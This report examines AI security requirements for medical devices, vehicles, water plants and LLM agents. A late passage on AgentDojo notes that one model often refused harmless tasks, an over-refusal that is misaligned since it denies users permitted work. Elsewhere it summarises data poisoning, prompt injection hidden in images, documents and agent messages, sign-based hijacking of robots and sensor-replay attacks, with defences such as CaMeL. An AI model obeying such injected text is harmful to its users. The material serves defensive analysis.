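The FDA lists seven AI risks that a cyber threat could affect. Four are kinds of attack described earlier: data poisoning, model inversion or theft, evasion, and data leakage. For the triage tool, these would include planting mislabelled scans in the training data, using the model's answers to copy it, altering a scan to hide a bleed, and extracting patients' records.

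The other three, overfitting, bias and performance drift, often occur without an attacker. A model is overfitted if it fits its training data too closely and performs poorly on new patients. Performance drifts when the patients or the scanners change. The FDA is concerned that someone could cause these faults deliberately, for example by altering the training data so that the tool misses bleeds in older women, or by shifting its input a little each month. A company that finds such a fault should therefore check who had access to the data before treating it as an accident.

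The draft's minimum security tests for AI devices are fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing sends malformed input to a program to see whether it crashes, and in penetration testing people try to break into the system. Both are worth doing, but neither is designed to measure poisoning or evasion. A scan altered to hide a bleed is a valid file, so it could fool the model without causing any of the faults that fuzz testing detects. A penetration tester might show that an intruder can reach the scans, without finding out which changes would fool the model.

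The FDA asks companies to explain how their tests address the risks to the model, but it is much more specific about tests without an attacker. For those, the company should set the success criteria in advance, justify the sample size and give confidence intervals. Developers shouldn't have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. A company could apply the same rules to its attack tests. The draft also asks for results by sex, age, clinical site and make of equipment. These results are useful for security too, because an attacker can choose the group for which the tool works worst.

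After release, the company can monitor the tool's performance. If the tool normally flags 8% of scans, a fall to 3% would indicate a problem. But the hospital would be unlikely to notice one altered scan among thousands. The FDA warns that people are less likely to notice a decline in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process. The agency generally doesn't require a monitoring plan under the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

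### Can a company retrain the model without a new application?

A company that changes a device significantly may need the FDA's permission again before selling the new version. This is awkward for AI because models often need retraining. The National Law Review describes the FDA's solution, a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025.

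The company submits the plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. King & Spalding notes that each change must also comply with the quality rules.

Whether this helps with a security fix depends on the fix. Suppose a researcher finds that the triage tool misses bleeds in slightly altered scans.

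- If the company can solve the problem by patching the software that receives the scans, it generally doesn't need a new application, because FDA advice exempts changes that only strengthen security and have no other effect on the device.
- If it has to retrain the model on new scans, it can use a plan that already covers such retraining, provided the new model passes the tests in the plan.
- If it uses adversarial training, the new model may miss more bleeds in ordinary scans, just as the hardened pedestrian detector missed more pedestrians. A plan that allows no loss of accuracy would rule out such a model, and the company would probably have to apply again.

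Section 524B can therefore require a quick fix that the company isn't yet allowed to release. A plan can reduce this problem for changes the company has foreseen, if it covers retraining for security reasons, limits how much ordinary accuracy may fall, and lists the attacks to repeat.

In the meantime, the hospital needs a way to work without the triage tool. It can switch the tool off and read scans in the order it used before, though some patients will wait longer. A patient whose insulin pump relies on an AI model may not be able to do without it, so the pump's maker needs a safe fallback before release.

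### Poisoned text and hidden instructions

An attacker may need little access to make a medical language model produce harmful content. In a 2025 study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues trained language models on The Pile, a large public collection of text, after replacing some of it with medical misinformation. In one test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which another language model wrote for about $5. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the unaltered text.

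The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital could not have told them apart by comparing scores. The researchers then checked the models' statements against a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, but its combined score (an F1 of 85.7%) implies that about one in five of its alarms was false.

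This experiment tested models outside a clinical workflow, so no doctor acted on the false claims, and the models were much smaller than current ones. The threat also depends on where the training data comes from. A medical chatbot may learn from web pages that anyone can write, but to poison the triage tool, an attacker would have to get false scans or labels into a hospital's archive or the company's dataset.

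The second experiment tested prompt injection. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues gave medical images to four general-purpose models that can read images and text: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Reka Core. They hid instructions telling the model not to mention the tumour, sometimes as text in the image that a person would hardly notice. They made 594 attacks, and all four models were vulnerable.

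They also tested only the models. All four are now old, and none was an approved device for reading scans. The result still matters to a hospital that passes images to a general-purpose model, because a patient can supply an image with writing in it. The triage tool, like the sign classifier, takes no instructions.

*SAMD*, a 2026 tool, instead examines the whole device by automating STPA-Sec, the method described earlier that starts from unsafe control actions. It treats every component around the model as a place where an attacker could insert false data, and searches databases of known vulnerabilities for ways to do so. This is useful in medicine because hospitals often connect the parts of a system themselves, after the manufacturer has finished the design. SAMD's developers applied it to five FDA-cleared devices. The tool identifies possible attacks, but nobody has shown how many would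 work in a hospital.

### From a late diagnosis to a test

For the triage tool, the loss is a patient's death or disability because a radiologist saw the bleed too late. Suppose the hospital's doctors decide that an hour is too late. (The figures in this example are invented.) The attacker knows the model's parameters and can alter the copy of a scan that goes to the tool, perhaps on its way to the supplier's cloud server, but not the copy that the radiologist reads.

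The hospital will accept late readings for at most 3% of the scans with bleeding that an attacker targets. Radiologists read all flagged scans on time, but on an average night 30% of unflagged scans wait more than an hour. The tool can therefore miss at most 10% of bleeds under attack, since radiologists would read 30% of the missed scans late, or 3% of all those attacked. On a busy night, 75% of unflagged scans may wait that long, which lowers the limit to 4%. The attacker can choose a busy night, so the requirement should set the limit at 4%.

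The hospital can make this requirement less strict with an alarm that sounds when any emergency head scan has waited 45 minutes. If staff then read 95% of those scans in time, only 5% of the unflagged scans are late, and the tool can miss up to 60% of bleeds and still meet the requirement. The alarm depends only on waiting time, so altering a scan's pixels can't defeat it.

The attacker could instead make the tool flag healthy scans. If he gets 30 flagged and a radiologist needs five minutes for each, a patient with a real bleed could wait two and a half hours behind them. The alarm wouldn't help much, because the staff would already be too busy. The tool should therefore also stop reordering the queue when flags rise far above the usual number, and leave the staff to use the referring doctors' ratings of urgency.

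Digital signatures, a generic security measure, may be the best mitigation. If the scanner signs each scan and the triage tool checks the signature, the tool can detect any change made in transit. Signatures can't protect a car's cameras from a sticker on a road sign, because the sign is altered before the camera records it. But someone attacking a CT scan will find it much easier to change the file than to change what the scanner records. Signatures don't help if the scan comes from another hospital that doesn't use them. The triage tool could flag every unsigned emergency scan, provided there are few of them.

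The company and the hospital would then need three tests:

1. Testers alter signed scans and check that the tool rejects them and alerts the staff.
2. They run an adaptive attack on unsigned scans from several sites. If the tool flags all 74 scans with bleeding, each from a different patient, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is just under 4%. They repeat this for each make of scanner.
3. They replay a busy night on a copy of the hospital's system, with radiologists at the screens, and measure how long the attacked scans wait.

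Only the third test covers the clinical workflow. It takes radiologists away from patients, but the 30%, 75% and 95% in the calculation are guesses until somebody measures them.

### Does a doctor's review count as a mitigation?

Human review can't protect patients from delay when a triage tool misses a bleed, because the radiologist may catch the bleed too late. Review could help more when a tool suggests a diagnosis, if doctors judged the evidence for themselves.

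Radiologists often fail to correct an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the mammograms were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

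Suppose an attacked diagnostic tool gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases. A company that assumes radiologists will correct 80% of these errors would expect errors to remain in 2% of cases. If the radiologists relied on the tool as much as those in this experiment did, errors would remain in between 5.5% and 8% of cases. The experiment can't give an exact figure for another hospital, because a wrong category doesn't always change a patient's treatment, and radiologists might trust a tool more if it were usually right.

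Explaining the AI's answer may not solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases to 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73.0% correctly without AI. A systematically biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it also showed which part of the X-ray it had relied on. Neither study involved an attacker, but a doctor would face the same problem if an attack made the AI give a plausible wrong answer.

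Review is weaker still if the attacker also alters the radiologist's copy of the scan. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, used AI to add lung tumours to real CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists misdiagnosed more than 90% of the altered scans, and still misdiagnosed most of them after learning about the attack. A second reader of the same file would offer little protection. Checking the scan against a blood test, an earlier scan or the patient's symptoms might help, because the attacker would have to falsify those separately.

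The FDA takes some account of these limits. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* reports that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that advises doctors links time pressure to a greater risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The guidance can exempt some software from regulation as a device, but not tools that analyse medical images. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the approach in the paper would treat a function that a clinician continuously supervises differently from one that acts alone. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the FDA to this approach.

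Supervision by doctors should lower a device's security requirements only as far as a test shows that they catch its errors. A company can show doctors a mixture of correct and manipulated outputs at their normal workload and count how many errors they correct in time. Doctors may correct more errors if they record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, though this takes longer and reduces the tool's benefit. If the company hasn't run such a test, it should set the model's requirements as though nobody will catch its errors.

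## What do vehicles and industrial plants require?

A car on a motorway can't just switch off the software that steers it, and a town's waterworks can't stop pumping while engineers investigate an odd reading, whereas a hospital can switch off its triage tool and read scans in the old order. The software in the car and the waterworks moves heavy or pressurised things, often within a fraction of a second, which rules out some defences that would work elsewhere.

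Security checks in vehicles and industrial plants have to meet short deadlines. At 70 mph, a car travels about 3 m in 100 milliseconds. A pump controller may read its sensors and adjust the motor every 20 milliseconds, so a check that takes 50 milliseconds per reading is too slow.

In vehicles and industrial plants, continuous operation usually matters more than secrecy, so shutting down when in doubt isn't always safe. A bank that suspects an intruder can take a server offline to protect its customers' data. If a waterworks did the same with a pump controller, the pressure in the pipes could fall far enough to let dirty groundwater in. Stopping a large pump abruptly can also send a pressure surge through a pipe and burst it. A car that stops suddenly in the fast lane also endangers its passengers.

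The equipment also lasts for decades. A pump controller from 2005 may still be in use, and it may lack the computing power to run a modern model, let alone randomised smoothing.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires of a carmaker

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, motorcycles and trailers with at least one electronic control unit. In countries that apply it, the approval authority must refuse to approve any new type of vehicle that doesn't comply.

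The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. The system must cover each vehicle type from development and production until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. For each type, the manufacturer must do an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes suppliers and connected systems, put proportionate mitigations in place and test them. The authority checks the documents and runs its own tests on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated as high.

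After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks and respond within a reasonable time. At least once a year, it must report what it found and confirm that its mitigations still work. This duty suits AI systems because researchers may publish a new attack on them at any time.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider. Some entries cover AI-specific attacks without naming them. For example, one covers the theft of proprietary software, which would include copying the sign detector. Another covers supplied software designed to enable an attack, which could include a pre-trained model with a backdoor.

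Evasion does not fit any entry on the list well. One of the nearest entries is interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, for which the listed mitigation is security controls on systems with remote access. Another is manipulating what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor, for which the mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Neither mitigation would stop this attack or one that uses a sticker on a stop sign. The annex's suggestion to compare data from different sources would be more useful, but UNECE makes it for problems such as falsified mileage.

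A carmaker still can't ignore stickers on street signs, because it must assess "any other relevant risk" and find another mitigation where the listed one isn't sufficient. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A carmaker could argue that a sticker isn't such a threat, and the authority would have to decide.

The regulation requires "appropriate and sufficient" testing but sets no attack success rate. It leaves the "minimum performance levels" to each approval authority, which must share its criteria with the others before it grants its first approval. Two authorities could therefore start with different standards for evasion, or with none, although the regulation has a procedure for settling such differences. One proposal from May 2026, which the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs lists as under informal review, would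 exempt some ordinary equipment that has only a power connection to the vehicle.

### Malfunctions, limitations and attacks

A car may miss a stop sign because a memory chip has failed. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of this kind. The car may also miss the sign when every part works as designed, because the detector can't recognize it in low sun. ISO 21448 covers these limits of the intended function. If the car misses the sign because an attacker has put a sticker on it, ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard described earlier, applies.

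Three standards can thus apply to one missed sign, and the last two causes may involve the same weakness in the model. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes security as an important prerequisite for safety. Work on the detector's limits can also improve its security, since a second sensor that helps in low sun may also help against a sticker.

Engineers rate accidents and attacks differently. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure) and whether the driver can still prevent harm (controllability). These ratings determine a level from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous development. Salay and Czarnecki pointed out in 2018 that the standard relies on this rigour to make errors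 rare enough and doesn't focus on measuring the error rate. Exposure is a poor guide to attacks because the attacker chooses the situation.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* combines the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434 and applies both to the cameras of cars that drive themselves at least some of the time. A sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road gets a high rating for impact, a medium rating for feasibility because the attacker has to get close, and a high rating for overall risk. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, matter less for safety than for security, because an accidental one may leave the driver time to regain control, but an attacker can produce one to mislead the car. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and aren't based on incident data.

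ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on datasets, testing, monitoring and retraining. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the requirements from the following:

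- what the function is meant to do, and the safety requirements for the AI system
- the definition of the inputs it may receive
- its safety properties and the results of safety analyses
- weaknesses that come to light in operation

Security depends heavily on how a carmaker defines the inputs. If it defines them as traffic signs in normal condition, including dirty and faded ones, its tests could satisfy that definition without including any signs with stickers on them. The carmaker should therefore include printed materials such as stickers in its threat model.

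ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a threshold for evasion either. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The standard instead helps developers build a safety argument for each project. It doesn't cover hazard analysis, so the carmaker has to do that under the other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It says the existing standards don't provide this conversion for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over (Level 3). ISO/PAS 8800 may change soon, since ISO moved it to the "to be revised" stage in February 2026.

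### Guidance for industrial plants

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and valves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Its four principles are to understand the risks of AI, to consider whether the plant needs it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

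Under the second principle, operators should check whether established technology would do the job before they buy AI. CISA's worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, much like NIST's predictive-maintenance use case. The model should reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and false alarms should be "rare", though CISA gives no number. The only risk CISA includes in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. It leaves out missed failures, which could cause the downtime the model was supposed to prevent, and attackers who want to cause false alarms or missed failures.

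CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. They can invent plausible but false information, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. CISA says they could be used in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Predictive models are more common closer to the machinery. A language model that only gives advice can still affect safety if an operator believes a false statement about a valve.

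CISA also wants operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anybody notices them. Human oversight is easier for a weekly maintenance plan than for a pump controller. A controller with a 20-millisecond cycle makes 1,500 adjustments in the 30 seconds a person might need to understand an alarm. In fast control loops, people can set limits in advance and approve changes to them, but ordinary automation has to enforce those limits.

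The operator has to choose a minimum performance threshold for the AI. If performance falls below it, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control works only if the staff still know how to run the plant, and CISA warns that they may lose this skill when they rely on AI.

Network design can limit the damage from a successful attack. CISA recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access back in. If an attacker manipulates a model that can only read data, the model may give bad advice, but it can't control equipment such as valves.

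### How physics limits the attacker

CISA advises operators to include manipulated inputs and data poisoning in their threat models. An attacker who falsifies one reading in a plant also has to account for the others, because physical laws connect them.

Suppose a pump fills a water tank with a floor area of 500 m². (All the figures in this example are invented.) It delivers 360 m³ an hour and the town uses 260 m³. The water level must obey this equation:

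inflow − outflow = floor area × rise in level per hour

The level should therefore rise by 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 m, or 20 cm, an hour. If a fault reduces the pump's flow to 210 m³ an hour, the level falls by 10 cm an hour. An attacker can make the flow meter keep showing 360 m³ an hour, but after ten minutes the level will be 5 cm lower than expected.

To hide this, he also has to falsify the level sensor, or make the outflow meter show 410 m³, which would then not match the meters in the town. The pump's electricity use may also expose him, because a pump that moves less water usually draws less power. Each additional linked sensor makes the change harder to hide, because he has to control that sensor too.

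Cross-checking the readings doesn't help if they all pass through one controller and an intruder has broken into it. The intruder can replay readings from an ordinary day, which agree with one another. The plant therefore needs at least one source of information outside that controller. For example, an intruder on the network can't change what a technician hears beside a pump. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output with other sensors or their own senses.

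Small changes can also escape notice. If the plant tolerates a discrepancy of 5 cm an hour to allow for measurement errors, an attacker can hide a loss of 25 m³ an hour, about 7% of the pump's flow. Poisoned retraining data could make a learned detector tolerate a larger discrepancy. Attackers cannot poison the water equation this way because it isn't learned from data, but false readings can still satisfy it.

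Some faults don't affect the water until it is too late. A worn bearing may first show up only as vibration, so an attacker may need to falsify only one sensor to hide it.

### An attacker who hides a pump fault

Suppose the plant's detector uses vibration readings to decide once an hour whether a bearing is failing. The fault becomes measurable ten days before the pump seizes, and a repair takes three days. Staff therefore need a warning within the first seven days, during which the detector makes 168 decisions.

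An attacker who wants to hide the fault has to fool the detector all 168 times. If the decisions were independent, a detector that recognised the fault only 3% of the time under attack would still give a warning in time in more than 99% of cases. But they aren't independent if the attacker controls the vibration reading, because he can replay the signal of a healthy bearing all week. No improvement to the model will help against this, since the signal was recorded from a healthy bearing.

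The requirement should therefore apply to the plant:

*Even if an attacker falsifies every reading on the plant's network for ten days, staff must learn of a failing bearing at least three days before the pump seizes.*

A technician with a handheld vibration meter could barely meet this requirement by checking the pump every seven days, and checking every five days would leave some margin. At half an hour per pump, a round of 50 pumps takes 25 hours. The plant may not want this if it bought the detector to avoid such rounds. A cheaper option may be a second vibration sensor on each pump, wired directly to a warning light.

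### An attacker who causes needless shutdowns

Suppose the detector can stop the pump by itself. An attacker who wants a shutdown needs only one false alarm, and in 30 days he has 720 chances to cause one. To keep his chance of success below 1%, the plant would need a detector that he could fool at most once in about 72,000 attempts, again assuming the attempts are independent. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 215,000 test attacks without a success.

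It is much easier to remove the detector's ability to stop the pump. A worn bearing leaves days to react, so the detector can flag the pump for inspection. Overheating can destroy a pump in minutes, but a temperature switch wired directly to the motor can shut it off without AI.

If the plant still wants the detector to switch between a main pump and a standby, it has to know how long the town can do without both. With a reserve of 1,000 m³ in the tank and a demand of 260 m³ an hour, the water lasts about 3.8 hours. The second requirement could be:

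*No false reading or alarm may interrupt the flow into the tank for more than three hours.*

A fixed rule can enforce this by letting the detector's advice stop a pump only when the other pump is already delivering water. The signal that confirms the flow must come from a sensor wired directly to the device that applies the rule, or the attacker could falsify it too. Each pump is either delivering water or not, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so engineers can test all 16 combinations. The rule can't stop an intruder who takes over the pump controller from switching both pumps off. Access control and the plant's other generic software controls must prevent that.

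An attacker could also combine the two attacks by triggering false alarms every day until the staff ignore them. A real fault would then go unnoticed even if the attacker did nothing to hide it. CISA warns that false alarms, even accidental ones, distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The plant should therefore decide in advance when to stop relying on the detector. For example, after three alarms in a week that technicians can't confirm, it could switch to checking every pump by hand every five days until somebody finds the cause.

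## What changes when one general-purpose model serves many applications?

The maker of a pump detector knows roughly how serious a false alarm is because the detector has one job, but the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know what job the model will have. A bank may connect it to a payment system and a clinic to patient records, and the developer can't test products that don't exist yet. Training can make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but it can't teach the model which payments are normal for one bank's customers.

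The bank and the clinic know their applications, but they usually rent access to the model and can't retrain it. They can still decide what the model reads, which tools it can use, where its output goes and which actions a person must confirm. So most of the requirements for an agent have to cover these four things.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent that relies on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building a separate agent for each application and limiting what it can do.

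### The same model in a bank and a clinic

Suppose a bank and a clinic build assistants on the same model.

| | Banking assistant | Clinic's records assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content it reads | Bills, emails, messages attached to incoming payments | Referral letters, patients' messages, scanned test results |
| Actions it can take | Read transactions, make payments, change customer details | Search and summarise records, draft entries, send letters |
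| Worst outcome | The customer's savings go to an attacker | A patient receives a drug that the record warns against |
| Requirement | No text that the customer didn't write or approve may choose a payee, raise an amount or change a password | No outside document may hide or alter an allergy or prescription, open another patient's record or send data out |

The bank's worst outcome requires an action that ordinary software can block. The payment system can block any payment to a new payee until the customer approves it, whatever the model outputs.

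The clinic's worst outcome may occur when the assistant does only what it is permitted to do. For example, a doctor might ask for a summary, and hidden text in a referral letter could make the assistant leave out a penicillin allergy. The oncology experiment, in which hidden text made models overlook tumours, shows that this kind of error is possible.

The clinic can reduce this risk by having ordinary software copy allergies from the database straight to the doctor's screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine leaflets. The model only finds the relevant passages, and the patient sees them word for word. An attacker could still make the model leave out a warning, but couldn't make it show the patient a sentence that isn't in the leaflet.

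They also consider a chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor and explains the doctor's diagnosis. A patient could type instructions that make the chatbot misreport what the doctor said. In the safest version, the model converts the symptoms into a form with fixed fields, which leaves no room for instructions. But this works only for symptoms that fit the form.

### Separating instructions from data

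Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on one rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns:

- **Action selector:** The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as freezing a card, and never sees the results. This is very safe but inflexible.
- **Plan-then-execute:** The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't add an action, but it can change the contents of an email the agent was going to send anyway.
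- **Map-reduce:** A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can affect only its own answer.
- **Dual LLM:** One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no tools.
- **Code-then-execute:** The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data.
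- **Context minimisation:** The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply, in case the user is the attacker.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which some of the same researchers published in 2025, is a working version of code-then-execute. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explain how it works. Suppose a customer tells the banking assistant to pay the bill in a file:

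1. The planning model sees the customer's request but not the bill. It writes a short program to open the file, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels the bill's text with its source and with who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the account number and amount. If the bill also says to change the customer's password, nothing happens, because the program has no such step.
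4. The interpreter keeps track of which values came from the bill, including anything calculated from them.
5. Before the payment, a policy checks the values and their labels, and allows or denies the payment.

Without the policy, the program could follow its plan and still pay the attacker, because the bill could contain the attacker's account number. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a changed recipient address as an example of what the labels and policies are meant to catch. The bank has to write these policies itself. One policy could block any payment to an account number that came from a document, unless the customer has paid that account before or confirms it now. The clinic could use the same CaMeL software with a policy that stops one patient's data from going into another patient's letter.

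Policies work less well when the customer's request is vague. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A customer can give every detail of an action, leave some details to a file, or tell the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page. A standard attack on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with no defence succeeded in 87.5% of cases with open-ended requests like the to-do list, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. A bank could reasonably refuse open-ended requests, or ask the customer to approve each payment on the list.

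Asking users to confirm actions has limits too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can hide data in an email using invisible characters. A bank customer can quickly check the name and amount on a payment, provided the bank's software takes them from the payment order and not from the model's description of it. A doctor who had to check every line of a summary against the full record would probably save no time by using the summary.

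### How AgentDojo tests an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents are both useful and secure in simulated versions of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each setting has its own tools, ordinary tasks and attackers' goals. At the bank, the user may want to pay a bill, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his account. At the travel agency, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for a user who may have asked for a cheap, highly rated one in London.

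The test pairs each task with each attacker goal in the same setting. The bank's 16 tasks and nine goals make 144 attack cases, and the travel agency's 20 tasks and seven goals make 140. The original test had 629 cases, but the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used has 949 because the workspace has 14 goals instead of six.

AgentDojo measures the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. Software checks what changed in the simulated bank, such as whether money moved. An AI judge would be less reliable because the injected text might mislead it too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, a failed attack isn't evidence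 that the agent is secure.

These are system-level results for the agent in its simulated setting, but they leave out the bank's fraud checks and any customer who might notice a strange payment.

In 2024, the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested completed fewer than 66% of tasks when there was no attack. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read. By October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues had measured task success rates of 88.7% for GPT-5.5 and 73.2% for Claude Fable 5. Claude often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the test looked like an attack.

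These averages combine all four settings, so a bank should look at its own 144 cases. Even if every attack in those cases failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.1%. The actual bound is probably higher because the cases reuse the same 16 tasks and nine goals. The clinic would have to build its own test, since none of the four settings resembles a clinic.

### What CaMeL costs

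*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Newer tests confirmed the protection but found a larger loss of task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also lost the most ordinary tasks on four of the five models.

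The loss occurs partly because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output so that the model could write code to read it. Stronger models handle this restriction better. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest.

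A firm can also choose a weaker defence that reduces performance less. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the permission checker Progent lowered performance by at most 7 points. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of their adaptive attack from 52.4% to 7.7%. That might be enough for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but hardly for one that makes payments.

Products that divide work among several agents have a further problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents. One coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary to go to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

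The coordinating and database agents handled this text as data. But the coordinating agent then included the summary, with its hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions and also sent the email. The system leaked the data even though each agent worked as designed.

The researchers' remedy is to send requests and data between agents separately, and to block any request that contains text from a tool. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. The table shows the attack success rates:

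| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL also between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All these tests ran without policies, so the improvement came only from separating instructions from data. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks, and its low rate is probably not a sign of security.

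### Signs that give orders to robots

Some experimental robots and vehicles use vision-language models, which can read text in a scene and act on it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could control such a machine with a printed sign. The attacker in the study knows the machine's task and the instructions its maker gave the model, but not the model's parameters.

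They first had a language model suggest short commands, try them on the target model and learn from the failures. A search program then looked for the best combination of wording and colours by repeatedly trying many, keeping the most successful and looking for similar ones. Each sign had to work on many images, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture. Colour mattered as well as wording. In one street scene, a sign reading "Proceed" failed in one set of colours and succeeded in another.

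On images that the search had not used, the signs made GPT-4o give the attacker's answer in 71% of drone-landing tests, 82% of driving tests and 91% of tests in which a drone looked for a police car. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 51–67%. But InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 15–33% of cases even without a sign, so the attack did not cause all of these errors.

Burbano and colleagues also used printed signs to test a small robot car with another vehicle in its way. GPT-4o told the car to drive on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle, 93% when it stood nearby, and 4% when there was no sign. In one reply, GPT-4o noted a possible collision but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

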